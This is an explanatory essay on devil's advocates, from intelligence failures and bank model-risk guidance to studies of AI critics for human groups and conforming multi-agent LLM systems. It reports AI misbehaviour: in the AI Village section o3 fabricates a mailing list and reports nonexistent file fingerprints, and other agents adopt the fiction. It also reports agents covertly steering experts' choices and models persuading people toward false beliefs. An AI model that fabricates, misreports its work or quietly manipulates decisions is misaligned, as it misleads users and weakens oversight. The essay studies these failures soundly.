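The military received at least five more warning signs the night before the attack, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. They included the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza and suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment. Officials explained each one away, mainly because similar things had happened before without an attack.

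That reasoning can be sound for each sign alone but wrong for all five together. Suppose an attack begins on one night in 10,000. Each sign appears on 80% of the nights before an attack and on 20% of other nights. A single sign raises the chance of an attack to only about 0.04%, which is easy to dismiss. If the signs are otherwise independent, all five together raise it to about 9%. Real signs often share a cause, such as a training exercise, so the true figure would be lower, but still far higher than for any one sign.

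A devil's advocate could point this out, but that would help only if one were on duty that night and somebody listened, whereas a circuit breaker would not depend on persuasion. With the same invented figures, a rule that raised the alert whenever four of the five signs appeared would catch 74% of attacks and cause two or three false alerts a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdensome an alert is and whether commanders keep taking alerts seriously.

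### The office the United States did not create

American intelligence agencies had also misjudged the 1973 war. Two days before it began, they jointly reported that major hostilities were unlikely. According to Marchio, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, then asked for "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. In January 1974 one of his staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and by November the staff had written a proposal based on interviews with senior intelligence officials.

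Most of those officials opposed a permanent office. Some argued that analysts should settle their disagreements while drafting a report, when it was still easy to change. Others thought the role would push its holder towards extreme positions, partly because everyone would know it was an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do, besides worry, about a contrary view that the agencies did not endorse.

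Even the skeptics saw some use for a devil's advocate when the unlikely outcome would be very serious for the United States. That restriction seems sensible, since a critic who speaks rarely is harder to ignore. But according to the proposal, the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any real effect. Colby's initiative ended without a decision, though its lessons helped inspire the Red Cell, a unit for alternative analysis that the director of central intelligence set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

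### Effective challenge in banks

US bank supervisors have tried to define what gives a critic influence. Banks rely on mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a faulty model can mislead a whole bank. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) asked for "effective challenge" by informed people who could identify a model's weaknesses and bring about changes. (The OCC supervises national banks.) The guidance gave three conditions:

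- **Incentives:** The critics should be separate from the people who build the model, and the bank's pay and culture should reward criticism.
- **Competence:** They need enough technical knowledge to analyze the model.
- **Influence:** They need explicit authority, stature in the organization and support from senior management, so that the bank acts on the problems they find.

The guidance also explained why the people who use a model are unreliable critics of it. They tend to examine only the parts that affect their own results and are less likely to question an error in their favor. A trading desk, for example, has little reason to complain about a model that overstates its profits.

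By these standards, the Israeli office had competence, and its separation from the analysts gave it reasonable incentives. It also had stature and access, which are part of influence, but it seems to have lacked any way to ensure that somebody acted on its warnings. A modest remedy would be to require the recipient of each warning to reply in writing within a few days and state what evidence would change their mind. This would force decision makers to engage with the argument without letting the critic put an army on alert.

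On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the idea of effective challenge but describes it more briefly.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Why critics will speak up | Separation from developers, suitable pay and culture | Enough independence to stay objective |
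| What critics must know | Technical knowledge and modeling skills | Appropriate expertise |
| Why the bank will listen | Authority, stature and management support | Organizational standing and influence |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The change surprised many banks. One model risk executive described "a state of mass confusion" in Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*.

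Both versions are based on supervisors' and banks' experience rather than experiments, so they are better evidence of what practitioners think a critic needs than of how many losses critics prevent. The supervisors left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. They planned to ask for information on how banks use it, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). Until they issue something more specific, a bank that lets an agent approve loans must decide for itself who challenges the agent's decisions and what happens when the challenger objects.

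## AI devil's advocates that address people

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) observes that experts who give work to an AI agent usually expect to make the important decisions themselves. But a randomized trial from the company's fellowship program found that the agent's preferences settled most of them. This weakens any safeguard that relies on a person to catch an agent's mistakes. One possible remedy is a second AI that argues against the first, or against the people it advises.

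### How often people follow an AI

For the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what. Each analyst worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advice program at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend what to do with it. Each analyst made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

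A coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know its preference had been assigned. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The rate varied little between decisions, from 81% for choosing which farms to include to 92% for choosing how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

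An analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched its lean half the time. If the agent settled 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% independently, they would match it in 72% + 14% = 86% of cases. So the agent probably settled about 72% of the decisions, somewhat less than the 86% match rate.

Analysts who had expressed a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

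The final recommendation depended less on what the agent said about it directly. When the agent favored expanding the program, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. But the agent had already influenced the numbers by then. In an exploratory analysis, knowing which way the agents leaned was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the program, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

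The analysts' accounts showed little of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who read their justifications would have been unlikely to notice that several analysts' reasons came from the same source.

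Both options in this trial were always reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The researchers had also made the agents lean more strongly toward one option than they might in ordinary work. The agent may have helped in other ways, since 3 of its 50 users made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 analysts who chose to work without it. That comparison is weak because those 11 had less experience on average.

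Deferring to an AI does more obvious harm when its advice is wrong. In July 2026 Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released results from five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that when an AI offered deliberately wrong suggestions, people admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

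### Four devil's advocates for a group

Chiang, Lu and colleagues had found in earlier work that groups relied too heavily on an AI's recommendations more often than individuals did. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024) tested whether a language model acting as a devil's advocate could correct this.

In one experiment, 350 people in 120 groups, mostly of three, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person read a short profile of the defendant and made a prediction alone. The group then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text, and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

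The researchers deliberately made RiskComp flawed by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes out of its training data. Participants first saw it get six of eight practice cases right, but none of those cases involved defendants from the missing group. Two of the eight cases that counted did, and RiskComp was right on only 37.5% of such cases, compared with 62.5% of the others. Its average accuracy was therefore about 56%, well below the 75% that the practice cases had led participants to expect.

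The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old. It came in four versions: it argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view, and it was either static or interactive. The static version asked three short critical questions at the start and then stayed out of the discussion. The interactive version checked whether the writer of each message was analyzing the case, then whether the writer sided with the view it had to oppose, and challenged the reasoning only if both were true.

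| Target of the objections | When it spoke | Groups | Accuracy, compared with no devil's advocate | Reliance on RiskComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskComp | At the start | 28 | No significant change | Slightly more agreement when RiskComp was right (p = 0.06) |
| RiskComp | Throughout | 28 | Higher (p = 0.047) | No significant change |
| The majority | At the start | 23 | No significant change | No significant change |
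| The majority | Throughout | 17 | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations. A right-or-wrong score has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the gain was at most about 7 percentage points, or one extra correct decision in roughly 15 cases.

Even this gain could be luck. Chiang and colleagues compared each of four devil's advocates with the 24 groups that had none. If none of the four had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one test would reach the usual 5% significance level about 19% of the time.

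The improvement also came mainly on the types of defendant that RiskComp had been trained on, where it was least needed. No style significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong predictions. The devil's advocate was given RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training, so it had no basis for objecting more strongly where RiskComp was weakest. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving it that information.

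They suggest that challenging the majority may have done so little because the model's arguments were too weak, or because the challenge damaged people's confidence and willingness to talk. The study's design may also be a reason. When the majority and RiskComp agree, both kinds of devil's advocate argue for the same answer. But if two members predict that a defendant will reoffend and RiskComp predicts the opposite, a devil's advocate aimed at the majority argues on RiskComp's side. It therefore adds to the pressure to defer to RiskComp just when people have reached a different view on their own.

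### What the groups thought of it

Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp wrote about 198 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. Besides objecting, interactive versions sometimes invited particular members to explain their view, and one reminded a group that the 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile.

The interactive devil's advocates could also be tiresome. Some repeated an argument several times or asked about facts that the profile didn't contain, and one participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own". Participants still rated the interactive versions as more collaborative and better in quality than the static ones.

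An AI devil's advocate is partly meant to spare any human member the unpopularity of dissenting, but members of groups with RiskComp's interactive critic still rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.8 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. They also rated their own performance lowest of any condition, although their accuracy was the highest. Lower self-ratings may be healthy if groups are otherwise overconfident, but a team that believes the critic is hurting its performance will probably stop using it.

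The participants were anonymous strangers without relevant expertise who worked together once. They also knew that the AI was playing devil's advocate, since it appeared in the chat as a red skull. In Nemeth's experiments, knowing that a human dissenter was playing a role was enough to remove the benefit of the dissent. A team of doctors or loan officers might take a well-informed AI critic more seriously, or lose patience with it sooner.

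### Reflection before the discussion

An AI can also stay neutral and prompt people to examine their own reasoning. Li, Qian and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three (*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 2026). Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, or police use of live facial recognition.

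Before the discussion, participants each spent seven minutes talking with a neutral chatbot, answering written questions, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. The written questions covered the same points.

An AI model then scored the discussions on measures such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The writing groups did no better than the video groups, so the questions alone don't seem to explain the improvement.

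The judge was the same model as the chatbot, Gemma 4, which weakens the scoring. People who had just talked with the chatbot may have picked up ways of arguing that the model rates highly. Li and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, and found good agreement. But a full set of human scores, from judges who didn't know which groups had used the chatbot, would be more convincing.

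The chatbot doesn't appear to have pushed people towards particular opinions. About 30% changed their rating of the policy after talking with it, compared with 23% after writing and 17% after the video. By the end of the discussion, however, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions, and the direction of change didn't differ consistently between them.

The chatbot's effect on overconfidence is less encouraging. After written reflection, people rated their understanding of the policy lower than the video group did, as often happens when people try to explain something and discover gaps. The chatbot produced no such drop. But written reflection also left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

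The chatbot's benefit was also concentrated in the 303 groups whose members disagreed from the start. In the other 88, discussion quality was similar in all three conditions. With only about 29 such groups per condition, the trial could have missed a modest effect. But these groups are the most at risk of a false consensus, and a neutral question may not be enough when nobody in the group holds the opposing view.

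The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) also suggests that design details matter. Its 3,793 adult participants either got no AI advice, could click for it, saw it automatically, or got advice that encouraged reflection. Advice shown automatically made people less inclined to stick with a meeting room just because of what they had already spent on it. But the effect varied with the type of bias, and the AI sometimes supplied a plausible reason for a bad choice.

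### What happens when an AI disagrees

How people respond when an AI disagrees with them probably depends on the kind of question. A personal dilemma, such as whether to move away from an aging parent, has no answer to look up, so a person can accept everything the AI says and still reasonably give more weight to something else. On a factual question, a good objection can show people that their answer is wrong. An AI's objections might therefore lower people's confidence on factual questions even if they don't on dilemmas.

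Confidence is also a poor measure of whether a challenge has succeeded, because people who change their answer may be just as sure of the new one. In the Anthropic trial, analysts often switched when the agent opposed their stated preference, but those who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others. Measuring only confidence would have missed most of the agent's influence.

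Direct evidence shows that AI arguments can change beliefs about facts. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which one-to-one conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, which reports that language models can effectively persuade people to believe such theories. An AI critic can therefore move people toward false beliefs as well as away from them, so its persuasiveness alone is not a reason to use one.

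What matters is whether people give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. For yes-or-no questions, if the critic objects to every answer,

accuracy afterwards = *p* + (1 − *p*)*w* − *pr*

Here *p* is the share of answers that were initially right, *w* is the chance that an objection makes someone abandon a wrong answer, and *r* is the chance that it makes them abandon a right one. Suppose people start with 70% of their answers right. If they abandon 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, accuracy rises to 75%. If they abandon 40% of each, it falls to 54%.

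The more accurate people are at the start, the more selective they have to be about changing their answers. At 70% accuracy, the critic helps only if they abandon wrong answers more than 2.3 times as readily as right ones. At 90%, the ratio must exceed nine. The analysts in the Anthropic trial switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed them. If people gave up right answers at that rate, a critic that objected every time would reduce their accuracy from 70% to 58%, even if they also corrected every wrong answer. They would probably give up right answers less often than that, since the analysts were choosing between two reasonable options.

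Some evidence suggests that experts can be selective about which AI answers they trust. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked doctors to rank AI answers to medical cases by how much they would rely on them. The doctors gave the top rank to about 95% of the correct answers from an agentic version of OpenAI's o3 and to 24% of its wrong ones. For a version without the agentic features, the figures were about 47% and 27%. A ranking may overstate trust in wrong answers, because something has to come first even if every answer is bad. Still, the doctors recognized correct answers much more often with the agentic version, so their selectivity seems to have depended partly on what the AI showed them.

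A critic could also object only when it finds a specific problem, such as a defendant unlike any in RiskComp's training data. This would put fewer right answers at risk, but the critic would stay silent in many discussions. Users might take that silence as agreement unless they know it doesn't mean the answer is right.

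## A dissenting agent among AI agents that agree

An AI critic can also criticize other AI agents. One dissenter may be enough to undo conformity, but it can do little about an error it shares with the group.

### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistake, using stored answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

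Models can easily agree more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the overlap matters when choosing a challenger, whatever its cause. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. At equal accuracy, two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often on HELM, and 7 on Hugging Face, than two from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed.

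A model is also a poor reviewer of mistakes it shares. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A challenger that shared the other agents' mistake would likewise let it pass.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this figure may include questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

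The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%. But 15 independent models of that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, so shared errors eliminated more than half of the potential gain from voting. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they conclude from the 98.4% figure that the group collectively knew the answers.

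### How agents give way to a majority

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measured conformity by having models answer reasoning questions alone, then again after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. Five models, each the largest in its series, lost 23.5% of their right answers on average. The loss rose to 31.3% when the six agents had earned some trust by answering correctly in earlier rounds.

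The largest loss came when the six had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer. The models got wrong 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone, apparently because they had learned to distrust the group. If a challenger objects every time and is usually mistaken, the other agents may likewise learn to reject its good objections.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested four small models and found that they conformed more to other participants' answers on questions where they had started with less confidence. Llama-3-8B lost many right answers when the other participants all gave the same wrong answer, but few when they gave a variety of wrong answers, however many participants there were.

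Agents sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. When the agents reconsidered without seeing anyone else's answer, they changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to another agent's answer when the agent could see what the others had chosen. Weng and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their figures may include answers that would have changed anyway.

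### The contact list that never existed

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models work together on open-ended projects. Four of them were organizing an event in San Francisco when OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts that o3 told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file with the list's name, and created an empty one. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts.

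According to AI Digest, o3 reported digital fingerprints of files that were not there. Several users told the agents that the list had never existed, and one explained that an agent had probably made it up and the others had then recorded it in their memories.

An agent can often catch a fabricated claim within the same session by checking its log of actions. But agents carry their work forward in summaries. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that after enough summaries, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as given.

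Using models from several companies offered little protection here, because one agent made the mistake and the others copied it, including some that would not have made it alone. Users who were right and had better information also objected. Their corrections probably had little effect because the agents' notes still contained the list, so each agent that checked its notes found the false claim again. A challenger in this position would need the power to correct the notes, or at least to mark the claim as disputed.

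### What one dissenter changes

Zhu and colleagues added a devil's advocate to their groups, an extra participant who gave a different wrong answer. This noticeably reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the two models that had conformed most, and reduced it less in Mistral and Qwen2, which had resisted better. In a related test, a user suggested wrong answers to trivia questions. Llama-3-8B accepted them 25% of the time, but only 12% when the prompt also contained a second wrong answer. Its share of right answers rose from 75% to 88%.

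A dissenter who is right can do much more. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, chose 400 humanities questions on which Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer a probability above 80% when asked alone. Three other models then argued for the same wrong answer. Llama received their arguments in a user message, as its own supposed earlier replies, or as results from a software tool. The researchers then replaced one of the three models with a dissenter who argued for the right answer. The table shows how often Llama switched to the wrong answer.

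| How the arguments arrived | All three wrong | One dissenter, with an argument | One dissenter, without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 75.8% | 5.3% | 13.3% |
| As the model's own earlier replies | 97.8% | 24.5% | 34.8% |
| As results from a tool | 97.8% | 44.3% | 55.3% |

The dissenter reduced yielding to the wrong answer by 54 to 73 percentage points, depending on how the arguments were presented. An instruction to be skeptical of what other models had said worked nearly as well against an attack that cited other models, cutting yielding from 75.8% to 10.8%. But when the prompt asserted the wrong answer without mentioning other models, the same instruction cut yielding only from 64% to 50%.

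The size of the effect depends on how the researchers measured it. They first supplied the opening words of the model's reply and judged from its internal activity whether it was closer to the right or the wrong option. Measured this way, one dissenter in groups of four cut the model's rate of yielding from 80% to 13%. When they didn't supply the opening, the drop was still large, from 68% to 36%, but less than half as big.

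### Why the dissenter had to be right

The dissenter in this experiment both broke the group's unanimity and endorsed the answer the model already preferred. When the dissenter stated the answer without an argument, about 80–90% of the benefit remained, so the model was responding mainly to which answer the dissenter chose. A deliberately poor argument for the right answer was worse than no argument when it was presented as one of the model's own replies or as a tool result.

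The devil's advocate in Zhu and colleagues' experiment helped even though it named another wrong answer, a case Kumarappan and Mujoo did not test, so breaking unanimity has some value by itself. But Hao and colleagues found that one correct peer helped only a little in a less favorable setting, where three of an agent's four peers backed the same wrong answer. Agents answered 5.6% of the questions correctly when the fourth peer was also wrong and 14% when it was right. Accuracy passed 60% only when two of the four peers were right.

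The difference is probably due to the agents' initial knowledge. Llama had started with high confidence in the right answer to every question in its test, so a single agent that agreed with it was enough to restore that answer. An agent without that knowledge has no particular reason to accept one agent's answer over the answer given by three others.

A real challenger can't know in advance that it is right. If its task is to oppose whatever the group proposes, it will argue for a wrong answer every time the group is correct. The dissenter was so effective in the laboratory because agents readily follow an unsupported answer, and that same readiness could lead them to adopt the wrong one.

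### Useful and harmful changes of answer

Challenges make a group of agents or people more accurate only if they correct more answers than they make wrong. Tests that use only questions the model can already answer show how well a dissenter protects right answers, but not whether a challenger that objects to everything would improve the group's answers overall.

Hao and colleagues recorded changes in both directions. Among 3,277 answers that had survived reconsideration, 960 changed to match another agent's:

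| Change of answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 349 | 36% |
| From right to wrong | 295 | 31% |
| From one wrong answer to another | 316 | 33% |

The net gain was 54 right answers out of 960 changes. Eliminating conformity altogether would therefore have made these agents slightly less accurate.

To reduce the harm, the researchers then used the first round of answers to predict which agents were most likely to follow their peers, and gave the top fifth an instruction encouraging independent judgment. Harmful changes in this group fell by 1.4 percentage points, but useful ones fell by 2.1 points. Accuracy did not detectably improve. It fell by an estimated 0.8 points, with a margin of error from a 3.5-point fall to a 2.0-point rise.

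Encouraging independence worked far better when the researchers used the answer key to select agents. Among agents that had started with the right answer, kept it on reconsideration and were at high risk of abandoning it, harmful changes fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6. The researchers could make agents more independent and even predict which ones would conform, but without the answer key they could not reliably identify which agents should keep their answers.

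A challenger that argues well could make matters worse. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o was especially likely to give way, and had a single peer propose a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64% of the time when the peer only stated it, and 87% of the time when the peer also gave plausible reasoning about the question. The rates rose from 20% to 37% for a DeepSeek model and from 23% to 54% for a Qwen model. All of these rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

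### How well a model knows when it is right

One way around this would be to let agents revise their answers freely, then use a filter to undo only the harmful revisions. Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that if such a filter's only evidence comes from the model itself, it can do no better than the model's knowledge of its own accuracy. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so the filter has to know which original answers were right.

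Hu measures this self-knowledge with AUROC, the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that the model is always more confident in its correct answers. Across six model families, the best available signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. These signals included the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigned to its answers, and its internal activity.

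Even with a score of 0.89, a filter that blocks most harmful revisions would also block many helpful ones. The table gives estimates for a filter that blocks 90% of harmful revisions, assuming that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers.

| AUROC | Harmful revisions blocked | Useful revisions also blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 90% | 78% |
| 0.72 | 90% | 68% |
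| 0.89 | 90% | 33% |
| 0.96 | 90% | 12% |

Hu's own filter similarly caught about 95% of harmful revisions only by blocking most of the useful ones. The reasons a model wrote for changing its answer did not help, since a program trained on them did no better than chance. Hu also adjusted the internal activity of several models to increase or decrease their trust in their first answers. Within the practical range, this changed how often they revised, but harmful and useful revisions rose and fell together.

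The logic is sound, but it rules out less than it may seem to. If most revisions are harmful, a filter can raise accuracy by blocking nearly all of them, without distinguishing good ones from bad. Hu also counts every change away from a wrong answer as useful, even when the new answer is wrong too, and a third of the changes in Hao and colleagues' experiment went from one wrong answer to another. The measured scores come mostly from small, older models, and newer ones may judge their own answers more accurately.

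The other agents in Hu's experiments supplied only a count of votes, sometimes with their confidence, and no argument that the model could check. The limit does not apply when a challenger gives the agent new evidence, for example by finding a calculation error or producing a missing document.

### A diagnostic team with a devil's advocate

In an early study with encouraging results, Ke and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate a team of doctors discussing difficult cases. One agent made the diagnosis, another played devil's advocate against it, and others had roles such as keeping the discussion from ending too early. The researchers ran the simulation five times on each of 16 cases that doctors had first misdiagnosed because of a cognitive bias, such as fixing on an early impression.

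The team's initial diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. With the best arrangement of roles, the right diagnosis was among its top two after discussion in roughly three quarters of them. GPT-4 is now very old, so the result is interesting for how much the discussion improved on the initial diagnoses.

The choice of cases explains part of that improvement. The initial diagnosis was wrong in every case, so the devil's advocate was always right to object and could never talk the team out of a correct diagnosis. Suppose a discussion corrects 75% of wrong diagnoses but overturns 20% of right ones. On cases like these, accuracy would rise from zero to 75%. In a clinic where the first diagnosis is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall from 90% to 79.5%, because the team would lose 18 right diagnoses in every 100 cases and gain only 7.5.

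The 20% figure is invented, and the study could not have measured it. A fair test would include ordinary cases in their usual proportion. It would also include a team that reconsiders without a devil's advocate, since a second look can help even when nobody objects. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, individual accuracy on disputed questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and to 45.9% when they also read their peers' reasoning, so more than half of the gain came without input from other agents.

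### Blind answers, different models and new information

Blind voting prevents conformity when it would do the most damage. In Hu's simulated groups of 6 to 24 agents, the first answers largely settled the outcome. On one set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71–100% of the time. Groups that started mostly wrong did so only 0–32% of the time, so the few right agents in them rarely changed the outcome.

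A system could also use blind answers to decide when to call a challenger, accepting the answer if the agents agree and calling a challenger only if they disagree. This would save money, but it would miss most shared errors. Hao and colleagues' five agents agreed on 3,852 of their 4,900 questions. Their published accuracy figures imply that about 560 of those unanimous answers, or one in seven, were wrong. That is nearly half of the questions the majority got wrong, and a challenger called only after disagreement would not review any of them.

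Using a different model as the challenger should help with shared errors, but coming from a different company is weak evidence that a model will answer differently. In the Colombian law test, Claude Opus's answers resembled Gemini's more than they resembled Claude Sonnet's. A more reliable method would be to collect questions that the main model got wrong and choose a challenger that seldom gives the same wrong answers. The challenger also has to be accurate enough to be useful. Hu found that mixed groups of models scored 60–66% on a test where their best member scored 71–77% alone.

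Variety among agents helps when it produces different answers. In Hu's tests, a panel that was unanimously wrong caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a panel with mixed answers. Showing an agent the full range of answers, instead of a summary that makes the group sound united, is therefore an easy precaution. Whether a full debate improves on a simple vote is a separate question.

Hu concludes, as do Hao and colleagues, that agents need some independent way to check answers, such as a calculation, a search or a verification tool. Neither paper tested a challenger that had one, so this recommendation rests mainly on the failure of the alternatives. But correcting some mistakes clearly requires an outside source. Two of the ten hardest questions about Colombian law concerned a government resolution that was missing from the models' prompts, and another depended on a 2024 court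 ruling that probably came too late for their training. More discussion among the 15 models would not have supplied either text, but a challenger with a search tool could have looked them up.

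## Debate between AI agents, compared with voting and with a judge

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer a question, read one another's arguments and answer again, so each agent both proposes answers and challenges those of the others. A debate usually takes more computation than a vote, because each agent reads what the others wrote in every round. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the agents reach better answers than they would by voting or by checking their own work.

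### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described the procedure that many later studies use or adapt:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. The software sends each agent the other agents' answers and explanations, and asks for an updated answer.
3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds, using the latest answers.
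4. The group's answer is the one that all or most of the agents give at the end.

In one of their examples, two agents had to work out how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In the first round, one agent answered 595, while the other guessed the number of rubies by trial and error and answered 225. In the second round, after reading the correct solution, the second agent accepted that there were 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the third round, it also answered 595.

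In the main tests, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds. The table shows the share of correct answers on 100 problems of each kind.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67% | 77% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72% | 75% |
| Vote of three agents | 69% | 81% |
| Debate among three agents | 82% | 85% |

These early results made debate look promising. Du and colleagues found cases where every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote cannot do. But the four-point lead over voting in school mathematics could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 problems. The comparison was also unequal, because three agents write at least six answers in a two-round debate but only three for a vote. The agents often agreed confidently on a wrong answer.

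### Why debate may leave beliefs unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offered a mathematical reason to expect little from debate among similar agents. In their model, an agent's belief consists of units of support for each possible answer. An agent with three units for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each message the agent receives adds one unit of support for the answer in that message.

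Suppose this agent hears one message from a similar agent, so the message is right with probability 0.6. If the message is right, the agent has four units out of six for the right answer, and its belief rises to 67%. If the message is wrong, it has three out of six, and its belief falls to 50%. On average,

expected belief = 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

A particular debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but the average over many debates stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. In general, if an agent has *n* units of belief, a share *p* of them for the right answer, and hears a message that is right with probability *q*,

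expected change in belief = (*q* − *p*) / (*n* + 1)

An agent therefore gains from listening to more reliable peers, but if those peers also listen to it, they lose as much as it gains. Suppose two agents have five units each and start with beliefs of 80% and 40% in the right answer. After one exchange of messages, their expected beliefs are 73% and 47%, and the average is still 60%.

Debate helps the group only if right messages are more persuasive than wrong ones. If a right message came with an argument that the first agent could check, and so added two units, that agent's expected belief would rise from 60% to 63%. If wrong messages were more persuasive instead and added two units, it would fall to 57%. Debate should therefore work best where sound arguments are easier to recognize than unsound ones, as in a calculation that anyone can repeat.

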